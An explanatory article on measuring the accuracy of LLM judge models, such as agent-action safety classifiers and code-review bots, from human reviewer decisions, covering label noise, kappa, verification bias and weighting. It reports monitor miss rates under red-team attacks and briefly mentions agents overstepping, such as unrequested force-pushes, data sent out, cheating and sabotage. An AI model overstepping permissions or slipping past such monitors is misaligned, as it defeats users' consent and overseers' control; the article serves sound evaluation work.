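# Building evaluation sets from human reviewer decisions: label noise and feedback loops in judge-model evaluation

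## Judge models, their reviewers and how accuracy is measured

A judge model, or judge, is an AI system that gives a verdict on the output or action of another system. It may rule that an answer is wrong, that a chatbot's reply breaks a safety rule, or that a command is too dangerous to run. Most judges are large language models that receive the item along with written criteria, an approach researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". People review many of these verdicts in their ordinary work and accept or reject them. Developers who record these decisions can turn them into an evaluation set, a collection of labelled cases used to measure the judge and never to improve it, and compute how often the judge is right. The method is cheap and draws on real cases, but it can mislead badly because the people who supply the labels make mistakes, see only some of the cases, and often know what the judge has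 already decided.

### What judges do in 2026

The most familiar job for a judge model is grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as a low-cost substitute for human raters, used to decide whether an answer is correct, score it, or pick the better of two. Some of this grading is high-stakes. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), language models check chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis against seven criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion.

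Other judges watch AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files on their own. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks the coding agent's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar judge for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. This judge is a separate agent that approves or denies actions reaching beyond the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the judge and it denied 7. OpenAI also checks its internal agents after the fact. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor reads finished sessions,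 including the models' reasoning, and sends suspicious ones to people.

Judges and reviewers work together most often in code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the judge comments on possible bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI runs such a judge on every internal pull request, and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Anthropic reviews nearly all its own pull requests this way. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the tool, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

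### Why a judge needs a test of its own

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that judges' verdicts inform comparisons between models and decisions on whether to release them, so a judge's errors affect both. Auto-review let through about one in ten of the synthetic cases in which a coding agent overstepped, for instance by sending data where the user had not intended. Trębacz and colleagues created those cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier and found that it missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak spots, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use.

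Getting the same verdicts when a test is repeated does not show that a judge is accurate either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost identical verdicts from run to run but still strongly favoured answers because of their position. A good score on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where experts compare chat answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels rest on objective correctness. A team therefore needs to test a judge on the team's own cases to learn how well it works on them.

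### Why reviewer decisions look attractive as labels

Such a test needs labels, and good ones are expensive because violations are rare and experts must read a lot of harmless material to find a few. One practitioner guide, hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, recommends finding a single domain expert who marks each item pass or fail and writes down why, starting with about 30 examples. At the software company Honeycomb, three rounds of this process raised agreement between the judge model and the expert above 90%. The expert has to repeat this work whenever the system changes materially.

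Reviewer decisions are a by-product of work that people would do anyway. They cover the cases that users actually bring, and new ones keep arriving. Companies use these decisions for evaluation. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had approved themselves, to see whether it would hinder users. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a code-review bot whose suggestions the company scores by whether they appear in the merged code.

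A judge's measured accuracy depends on how its developer interprets reviewers' decisions. OpenAI's reviewers change the code in response to 52.7% of the judge's comments, while Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Anthropic told VentureBeat that "marked incorrect" means an engineer actively closed the comment without fixing anything, so a finding that everybody ignored would not count against the judge. The products differ, so these figures cannot be used to compare them, but a developer who counts ignored findings as accepted will get a higher score than one who counts them as rejected. Developers therefore need rules for turning decisions into labels. Coverage also matters. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their test set of known bugs contains only problems people had already found, so it cannot show whether a new finding is correct.

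### The measures, on 10,000 invented cases

Suppose a judge looks at 10,000 agent actions for violations of a safety rule. In truth 500 of them are violations. These are the positive cases, and the other 9,500 are negative. The judge flags some actions and passes the rest:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Judge passes | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
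| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

This two-by-two table comes from medical testing, where the same problem is much older. The definitions below follow *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote for makers of medical tests.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are positive: 500/10,000, or 5%.
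- **Sensitivity** is the share of positive cases that the judge flags: 400/500, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of negative cases that the judge leaves unflagged: 9,025/9,500, or 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are positive: 400/875, or about 46%. The medical name is positive predictive value.
- **Raw agreement** is the share of cases on which two sets of verdicts match. Between judge and truth it is (400 + 9,025)/10,000, or 94.25%, and then it also goes by the name of accuracy.

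More than half of the judge's flags are false alarms, even though its specificity is 95%. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 actions that are not violations, which produces 475 false flags, and there are only 500 actual violations. This imbalance also makes the flag rate a poor estimate of the violation rate. The judge flags 8.75% of the actions, but only 5% are violations, so the flag rate overstates the problem by 75%.

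A worse defect of raw agreement is that a judge could outscore the real one by never flagging anything. It would agree with the truth on 95% of these cases and miss every violation.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It asks how far agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging but ruled independently of the other:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 8.75% of cases, and 5% of cases are truly positive, so p_e = 0.0875 × 0.05 + 0.9125 × 0.95 = 0.871. With p_o = 0.9425, kappa is about 0.55. For the judge that never flags, observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is zero.

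That is why many researchers prefer kappa when positives are scarce. The psychosis study used it for this reason and found values from 0.56 to 0.75 between three judges and the human consensus. Kappa can differ widely from raw agreement. For the stronger judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably accounts for only part of the difference, because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called ties.

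Kappa has a weakness of its own, however. When one label dominates, chance agreement climbs towards observed agreement and kappa sinks, even between raters who see the hard cases alike. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this "high-agreement, low-kappa paradox" to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described it in 1990. The invented judge shows the effect if its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and only the mix of cases changes:

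| Prevalence | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Raw agreement with the truth | 94.85% | 94.25% | 87.50% |
| Precision | 14% | 46% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The judge is the same in every column, so moving from a 5% test set to a balanced one would by itself double precision, raise kappa by 0.20 and lower raw agreement.

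Collot and colleagues therefore argue for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 87.5% in all three columns. In one of their real cases, 83 of 1,000 responses were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. They call A the better judge, which follows mathematically for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave, but not for every purpose. Trębacz and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave up some recall in their code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. It seems safest to report sensitivity and specificity separately and let the reader weigh them.

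Even sensitivity and specificity stay stable only if the mix of cases within each class stays similar. A test set full of blatant violations will raise measured sensitivity, and the FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases overstates performance in use.

### From agreement to correctness

All the figures for the invented judge depend on a column headed "truly positive", which nobody has in practice. A developer who builds an evaluation set from reviewer decisions uses the reviewers' labels instead, and this substitution is easy to forget because the calculations are the same. The FDA insists on different terms for this situation. If a test maker compares a test with a fallible method rather than the best available way of establishing the truth, it should report positive and negative percent agreement, not sensitivity and specificity. Two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the FDA's worked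 example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211.

People do not agree with each other that well either. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three annotators labelled each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between humans was 0.80. The choice of human reference can matter more than the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%.

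Anthropic's safety tests include a rare case in which the judge's rulings, the humans' rulings and the correct rulings are all known. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command that should have been blocked. The judge blocked 937 of these commands and the testers blocked 143. Anthropic also reports that the judge blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the judge allowed. Judge and tester therefore agreed on only 247 commands, or 23%, and both wrongly allowed 110 of those. Using the testers' rulings as labels would have counted 800 correct blocks as false alarms and put the judge's precision at 15%, when it was actually 100%.

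So agreement with reviewers can be low for a good judge and high for a poor one. Agreement equals accuracy if reviewers rule on every case and never err. Under those conditions, the judge's 94.25% agreement on the 10,000 invented cases would also be its accuracy. Real reviewers often see few cases beyond those the judge flagged (875 in this example), and they get some of the flagged cases wrong.

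## From a reviewer's decision to a labelled test case

Even if reviewers rule correctly on all 875 actions that the invented judge flagged, the developer can still end up with wrong labels, because a decision goes through several steps before it becomes a test case. First the judge gives a verdict on an item. A reviewer then sees all or part of the item, often with the verdict beside it, and makes a decision, which the software logs. The developer applies a rule that turns the decision into a derived label, which is the label the test case will carry, and stores the item with that label so that later versions of the judge can be tested on it.

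### Accept copies the verdict, reject flips it

A yes-or-no verdict v is 1 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation". The derived label is v if the reviewer accepts the verdict and 1 − v if the reviewer rejects it. The error-free reviewers accept 400 of the 875 flags and reject 475, which gives 400 positive and 475 negative cases, all correctly labelled. The 9,125 actions that the judge passed get no label because nobody reviewed them, so the set leaves out every violation the judge missed.

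The rule works only with the verdict the reviewer ruled on. If the log holds the word "reject" but not the verdict, a developer might rerun the current judge to fill the gap. If the current judge's verdict differs from the original, flipping the new verdict produces the wrong label.

A reject gives less information about the correct verdict when the judge has more than two to choose from. If a judge rates actions as harmless, minor, serious or critical, and a reviewer rejects "serious", any of the other three labels could be correct. The developer can mark "serious" as wrong, but if the next version of the judge answers "critical", the developer cannot tell whether it has improved. Numerical scores make the problem worse, because rejecting a 7 on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 leaves ten possible scores. An accept is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have thought 7 was exactly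 right or just close enough to leave unchanged.

The remedy is to ask the reviewer for the right answer. LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* describes how this works in LangSmith, a tool for logging and testing applications built on language models. The reviewer opens the judge's score, types in the score it should have been, and can add an explanation. This takes longer than clicking "reject", but the case gets a complete label. (Teams can also give these corrections to the judge as examples, and a case used that way no longer belongs in an evaluation set.)

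### Reasons for a rejection

Flipping also assumes that the reviewer disagreed with the verdict, but people reject a judge's output for other reasons. A reviewer might agree that an action broke the rule but reject the flag because the explanation was wrong, because the judge called a small slip critical, or because the user already knew and didn't mind.

If this happens with 80 of the 400 correct flags in the invented example, reviewers accept 320 flags and reject 555, and the judge's precision appears to be 37% when it is really 46%. The reviewers have made no mistake about the actions, but 80 violations in the test set now have a negative label, and any future judge that correctly flags them will score lower for it.

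In code review this is common. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a commercial bot that comments on pull requests. They took 31,073 of its comments to which a developer had replied, from 239 public software projects, and sorted the replies into three groups. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% set off a discussion, for instance when a developer asked a colleague whether the bot had a point. With only two labels, these undecided cases would have ended up as accepts or rejects. The 17,500 rejections had several different reasons:

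| Why the developer rejected the comment | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 7,570 | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 4,141 | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 3,204 | 18.3% |
| The comment went beyond the aim of the pull request | 1,763 | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the matter | 822 | 4.7% |

Only the first row clearly contradicts the bot. In one of the other cases, the bot pointed out that a function had no error handling, and the developer replied that the prototype was not meant to have any. The comment was true, but the developer had a good reason to reject it.

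The bot's score depends heavily on how one treats these rows. Excluding the discussions, 39% of the comments count as correct if every rejection is an error, and 74% if only the nonexistent problems are errors. Lin and colleagues also class redundant and out-of-scope comments as invalid, which gives 65%. The appropriate figure depends on what the judge is for. The judge was right about the prototype if its job is to decide whether code has a defect, but wrong if its job is to decide whether a comment is worth a programmer's time. The developer needs to settle the judge's purpose before mapping any decisions to labels, or one test set will mix answers to two questions.

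When a model turns people's replies into labels, its mistakes go into the test set along with theirs. Lin and colleagues sorted 297 comments by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the other 30,776, after finding that it agreed with the human coders with a kappa of 0.74. Their instructions made "rejected" the default label. A reply with no sign that the developer agreed or would act could not count as accepted, and it counted as a discussion only if it tagged another person. So a reply that only asked the bot what it meant would probably have been labelled as rejected.

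### Reactions and silence

A thumbs up or down carries less information than a written reply, and its meaning depends on what people thought they were rating. Meta asked a fairly precise question. Developers testing a code-review system clicked a thumb on each issue to show whether they agreed with it, and also wrote a short critique (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025, *A Note on Code Quality Score*). The team collected this feedback on about 1,500 code changes. The critiques varied in quality, so the team had a language model rewrite and score them, dropped the poor ones, and trained a judge on the rest.

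To test the judge, Wong and colleagues took 100 reviews with a thumbs up and 100 with a thumbs down from the same feedback. The trained judge matched the thumb in 62% of cases, compared with 56% for the untrained model and 50% expected from guessing. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 62% runs from about 55% to 68%, so the gain from training may be partly due to chance. The test also cannot show whether the 62% reflects a weak judge or thumbs that are a poor guide to whether an issue was valid.

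A study at the software company Atlassian shows that problem more clearly because it used two kinds of labels. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a judge that checks review comments written by another model for hallucinations, meaning claims that the code change does not support. Researchers labelled 143 comments directly against this definition and found that 32 were hallucinated. The best version of the judge, which ran on Gemini 3, had a precision and recall of 0.85 on the 143 comments.

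The second set came from developers' reactions in daily use. Developers reacted to 557 of 2,000 comments, with 370 thumbs up and 187 thumbs down. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues took a thumbs up to mean that the comment was not hallucinated and a thumbs down to mean that it might be. They acknowledge that people may click thumbs up out of politeness or thumbs down because of personal taste.

Of the comments that the same Gemini version passed as free of hallucination, 67% had a thumbs up, compared with 66% of all rated comments, so a judge that passed everything would have done about as well. The judge also passed 65% of the comments that developers liked. Together, these figures imply that it flagged 35% of the comments with a thumbs up and about 36% of those with a thumbs down, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to the reactions. Other versions did somewhat better, but none by much.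 The paper describes the judge as well aligned with developers' preferences, which these numbers hardly support. Since the judge did well on the researchers' labels, the thumbs most likely measured mainly something other than hallucination. However, the two sets contain different comments, so the second may also have been harder to judge.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues left out the 1,443 comments that nobody reacted to, which gives an approval rate of 66%. Counting silence as acceptance would raise the rate to 91%, and counting only an explicit thumbs up as approval would lower it to 18.5%. CodeRabbit had written 332,693 comments in the projects Lin and colleagues studied, and they kept only the 9% that had a reply. Dropping silent cases seems better than guessing what they mean, but it leaves only the comments that prompted a response.

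Some developers infer a programmer's decision from whether the code changes after a comment, as OpenAI does with its code reviewer, instead of asking people. This provides labels for many more cases, but some will be wrong. A programmer may rewrite the line for an unrelated reason, which looks like acceptance, or agree with the comment but put off the repair, which looks like rejection. Lin and colleagues counted a new ticket in the project's to-do list as an acceptance, whereas a rule that only checks the pull request for changes would count the comment as ignored.

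### Decisions on the item itself

So far the reviewer has ruled on a verdict. In many products people rule on the item instead, and may not know that a judge exists. A user who approves a command says that the command may run, whatever the judge thought of it. The labels then follow a different rule:

| The person's decision | Label if the judge said "violation" | Label if the judge said "no violation" |
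|---|---|---|
| Accepts the verdict | Positive | Negative |
| Rejects the verdict | Negative | Positive |
| Approves the item | Negative | Negative |
| Denies the item | Positive | Positive |

The two rules are easy to mix up because software often uses the same words for both. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which documents the logs of its desktop agent Cowork, lists "accept" and "reject" as the possible decisions on an agent's request to use a tool. These are decisions on the item. If a judge had flagged such a request and the user let it through, the log would show "accept" although the user had overruled the judge. A developer who read "accept" as agreement with the judge would reverse the label.

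The same logs also record which of six sources each decision came from. Two of them, "config" and "hook", stand for settings and automatic scripts. The other four come from users and distinguish lasting permissions from temporary ones, and aborted requests from outright rejections. Anthropic records the same six for Claude Code. Many "accepts" are defaults that somebody set up earlier. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. When such a rule lets a command through, nobody has looked at that command, so the entry should not become a label. An aborted request is also doubtful as a label, since the user may have stopped the agent for reasons unrelated to safety.

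Even an explicit decision shows only how the reviewer answered the question they had in mind. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run something. Users probably give some of the approvals out of habit. Many of the rejected plans were presumably harmless, and the user just wanted the work done another way. Labelling every rejected plan as a safety violation would add many false positives to the test set.

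### Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a test set of 52 real dangerous actions from employees' sessions, which the company assembled to measure how many such actions its permission classifier lets through. Each action had either been denied by the employee or flagged afterwards. Anthropic says it curated and labelled these cases, so a denial identified a candidate but did not automatically become its label. This avoids many of the problems above but takes more work per case.

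The set also shows that a test case needs to include the conversation before the command. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. If the user had asked for a force-push, the same command would have been fine, so a stored case that holds only the command has no correct label. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The employee at the keyboard normally sees all of this, and may have denied an action because of something the classifier never received.

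The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions. Anthropic does not give the count, but 17% fits 9 out of 52. (Its 6.6% for the classifier's first stage alone fits no whole number of cases, so the figures may be averages over several runs.) The Wilson interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. For an observed share p in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

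(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval for the classifier's miss rate on dangerous actions runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take about 220 cases. In such a small set, each label also has a large effect on the estimate. If two of the nine missed actions had really been harmless, the miss rate would be 7 out of 50, or 14%.

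The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It applies to dangerous actions in general only if the 52 cases resemble them, but these cases are the ones that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used this set while building the classifier, both to tune its first stage and to choose what information the classifier should receive. The set is therefore partly a development set, and the 17% may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

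### Ordinary traffic as negative cases

To measure the opposite error, blocking harmless actions, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The classifier blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Anthropic reports this as the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. Its article doesn't describe labelling the calls, so calling 0.4% the false positive rate assumes that all of them were harmless.

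In the invented example, 5% of the 10,000 actions are violations. If the developer assumed that every action was harmless, all 875 flags would count as false alarms. The measured false positive rate would be 8.75% instead of 5%, and the 100 violations that the judge missed would count as correct passes.

Dangerous actions are surely much rarer in Anthropic's traffic than that, but the classifier blocks so little that even a few of them could affect the estimate. If 10 of the 40 blocked calls had really been dangerous, the false positive rate would be 0.3%. As long as the classifier blocks a larger share of dangerous actions than of harmless ones, treating all traffic as harmless makes its false positive rate look too high, so 0.4% is a cautious estimate for this traffic. For measuring how often the classifier interrupts people, 0.4% is the right number and requires no labels. The 10,000 calls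 provide no information about misses, because a dangerous call that the classifier allowed looks the same as a harmless one.

A more careful approach is to check some of the presumed negatives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for MALT, a 2025 dataset for testing monitors that look for cheating and sabotage by AI agents. Its staff and contractors reviewed 1,014 harmless runs by hand and kept them separate from another 8,229 that they presumed harmless. From the reviewed runs, they estimated that about 6% of the presumed ones had the wrong label. METR then reported its monitors' results on the reviewed runs only. The 6% applies to METR's own collection and is weak evidence about coding traffic at Anthropic. But on a set where the classifier blocks 40 of 10,000 calls, 20 wrong labels could account for half of the blocks. One person could have read those 40 calls in an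 afternoon or less and found out how many of the blocks were justified.

### What to store with each case

Most of these problems are manageable if the developer knows how each label came about. Besides the item, its context and the label, a case needs the following:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Judge version and its verdict | To apply the accept-or-reject rule to the right verdict |
| Whether the reviewer saw the verdict | To separate independent decisions from those that the verdict may have influenced |
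| Reviewer | To compare people and find those who decide unlike the rest |
| Time | To order decisions and match them with changes in the product |
| Criteria version | To know which rules the label follows |
| Reason for the decision | To tell a false verdict from an unwelcome one |
| How the case was selected | To know which cases the set represents |

The judge version matters even over fairly short periods. The share of CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years, while the bot and the models behind it changed. The overall acceptance rate of 36.4% is therefore an average over many versions and may not be accurate for any of them.

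Criteria also change. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the code repository in which the user is working, but companies can tell it which other storage and services to trust. Uploading a file to the company's own cloud storage may be a violation by default but harmless once an administrator has listed that storage. An evaluation that still uses the old label would then count a correct verdict as an error.

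A reviewer's screen may show information that influences the verdict. For a separate benchmark at Meta, engineers checked issues that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised, and they could see which model had raised each one. Wong and colleagues suspect that this favoured Claude. Their suspicion depends on knowing what the engineers saw, which the labels alone would not reveal.

Standard tools store only part of this. The fields LangChain lists for a LangSmith feedback record include the time, the criterion, the score, a comment, a correction and the person who gave the feedback. The record has no dedicated field for the judge's version, the version of the criteria, whether the reviewer saw the verdict, or how the case was selected. Langfuse, which makes a similar tool, recommends linking every test case to its trace, the log of the original run. A good trace may let a developer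 recover the judge's version later. It will rarely show what the reviewer saw or why the case was in the queue, so the software has to record both when the reviewer decides.

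## Which cases get reviewed

Even if reviewers never make a mistake and every derived label is correct, the judge's score can still be far from its true value, because people review only some of its cases and the reviewed ones differ from the rest.

### Reviewing only what the judge flagged

If people review only the 875 flagged actions in the invented example, they measure precision correctly, at 46%. But sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%, because the set excludes the 100 violations that the judge missed. Specificity appears to be 0% instead of 95%, because the only harmless actions in the set are the 475 that the judge wrongly flagged.

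A developer could fill in the missing labels by counting every unreviewed action as harmless. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes this practice in medical datasets, where patients who never had a laboratory test count as healthy. In the example, counting unreviewed actions as harmless brings measured specificity to 95%, almost exactly the true value, but measured sensitivity stays at 100%.

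A set like this also penalises a better judge. Suppose a new version flags 340 of the 400 known violations and 90 of the 100 that the old version missed. Its true sensitivity is 86%, up from 80%, but on this set it scores 85% against the old version's 100%. On harmless actions, the set favours the new version. The old version wrongly flagged all 475 of them, so the new one cannot do worse, and the set contains no harmless actions that only the new version might flag.

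Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences which patients get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of the PSA blood test in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men with a high reading, so they know little about cancer in men with a low one. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983.

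Machine-learning researchers met a related problem, called the selective labels problem, in courts and banks. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, pointed out that a defendant can fail to return for trial only if the court grants bail. The recorded outcomes therefore depend on earlier human decisions and do not represent all defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty with small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model or the loan officer was right when the model was stricter, but there were no such records for loans that the model would have approved and the officer refused.

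In verification bias, the test under evaluation selects which cases get labeled, whereas in selective labels a person does, and that person may act on information that nobody recorded. Evaluations of judge models can be affected by both problems, because the model's flags fill the review queue and people then decide which items to answer. Developers can usually still have someone read an old transcript, whereas courts cannot find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

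The cases people review can differ greatly depending on which of a system's outputs is used to select them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering assistant for a coffee brand. The assistant's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read the full conversations found 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a hard-coded check, and it ignored the judge model's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate again passed everything, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. A review queue based on the gate's failures would have been empty, while one based on the judge's notes would have contained those 125 conversations.

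### A random audit of the rest

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random, regardless of the judge's verdict, for people to label. Reviewers in the example already see every flagged action, so the audit only needs to cover the other 9,125. A 4% sample is 365 actions and contains, on average, 4 of the 100 missed violations. Since reviewers read one in 25 of these actions, each miss they find represents 25, so 4 misses give an estimate of 100 and a sensitivity of 400/500, or 80%. In total, reviewers read 1,240 actions instead of 10,000.

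The estimate is right on average but imprecise. The audit found 4 misses in 365 reviews, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.8%. That is 27 to 254 misses among all the unflagged actions, so sensitivity could be between 61% and 94%. The Wilson formula gives 61% to 91%. One more or one fewer miss would move the estimate by about four percentage points, and nearly 2% of such audits would find no misses, which would put the estimate at 100%. Narrowing the sensitivity interval to plus or minus five points would take about 2,600 audit reviews.

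Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in medicine. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10%, mostly those with high test results, had the definitive examination. When they repeated the selection on the same data, the number of missed cases found ranged from 0 to 4. The corrected measure of the test's accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, while the true value was 0.75. They also cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. None of its 435 participants was a known miss, and one known miss would have lowered the figure to 70%.

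Audits also need the same care as the main queue. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the standard test, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. According to the review, using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A company runs the same risk if experts read the flagged actions but somebody only skims the audit sample, because a skimmer will overlook some of the judge's misses.

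### Weighting by the chance of selection

The step from 4 misses to 100 is an instance of inverse-probability weighting. Every reviewed case counts as 1/π cases, where π is the chance it had of being reviewed. With y = 1 for a violation and y = 0 for a harmless action, the estimate is

sensitivity = (sum of y/π over reviewed cases that the judge flagged) / (sum of y/π over all reviewed cases)

Flagged actions are reviewed with probability π = 1 and unflagged ones with π = 0.04, so the weighted estimate of sensitivity is 400 / (400 + 4/0.04) = 80%. A developer who pooled the 1,240 reviewed actions without weights would get a sensitivity of 400/404, or 99%, and a specificity of 361/836, or 43%.

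For a yes-or-no test, Begg and Greenes' correction amounts to the same calculation. Cronin and Vickers work through an example of 500 imaginary patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to be ill. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to be ill. Counting only patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. But each biopsied patient represents 10 patients if the scan was normal and only 1.33 if it was abnormal. With those weights, sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so the scan misses many ill patients but correctly gives a normal result for most healthy ones.

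The chances of review can differ between actions, as long as the developer knows them. Suppose the judge also reports its confidence, and 80 of its 100 misses are among 500 borderline passes. The same 365 reviews could then cover 125 of the borderline passes, one in four, and 240 of the other 8,625, about one in 36. They would estimate the number of misses roughly as precisely as a random audit of 900 actions.

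Reviewing too few unflagged actions makes the estimate unstable. If reviewers read only 9 of the 9,125 unflagged actions, each stands for about 1,000, and finding one miss would lower the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 28%. Chang and Wiens warn of the same instability when doctors test nearly everyone with certain symptoms and hardly anyone without them.

Weighting cannot help when π is zero. Suppose 500 of the unflagged actions come from confidential projects that reviewers may not open, and those actions include 60 of the 100 misses. Even if reviewers read all 8,625 of the other unflagged actions, they would find only 40 misses and estimate sensitivity at 91%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this situation is normal when people's decisions determine which cases get labels. For instance,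 some defendants are ineligible for bail by law, so their outcomes on bail are never observed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with the experts' own decision wherever experts consistently agree, assuming that consistency reflects knowledge. For a judge model, that might mean labelling every request to list the files in a folder as harmless. This is a reasonable shortcut for trivial actions, but they acknowledge that experts may also be consistent because they share a misconception. If everybody considers a kind of action harmless, a miss could go unnoticed for a long time.

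The more cautious option is to report bounds. If none of the 500 confidential actions is a violation, the judge missed 40 violations in total, and if all of them are, it missed 540. Sensitivity is therefore between 43% and 91%, a range that contains the true 80%. D'Amour explains a similar method for comparing a model with human decision-makers. In that method, the uncertainty grows with the share of cases that the model would have approved and the humans refused. Without any audit, the bounds for the invented judge run from 4% to 100%.

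Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, likewise use weights when recorded information explains which cases were selected and bounds when it may not. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. A company that measures accuracy only on the outcomes it observed may wrongly conclude that it complies.

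### Selection on things nobody recorded

Weights also fail when the developer has the wrong value of π. Suppose nobody draws an audit sample and reviewers open 365 unflagged actions that catch their attention, often because the user sounded worried. The log records that 365 of the 9,125 unflagged actions were reviewed, but not the user's tone. If the reviewers find 20 misses and the developer gives each a weight of 25, the estimates are 500 misses and a sensitivity of 44%.

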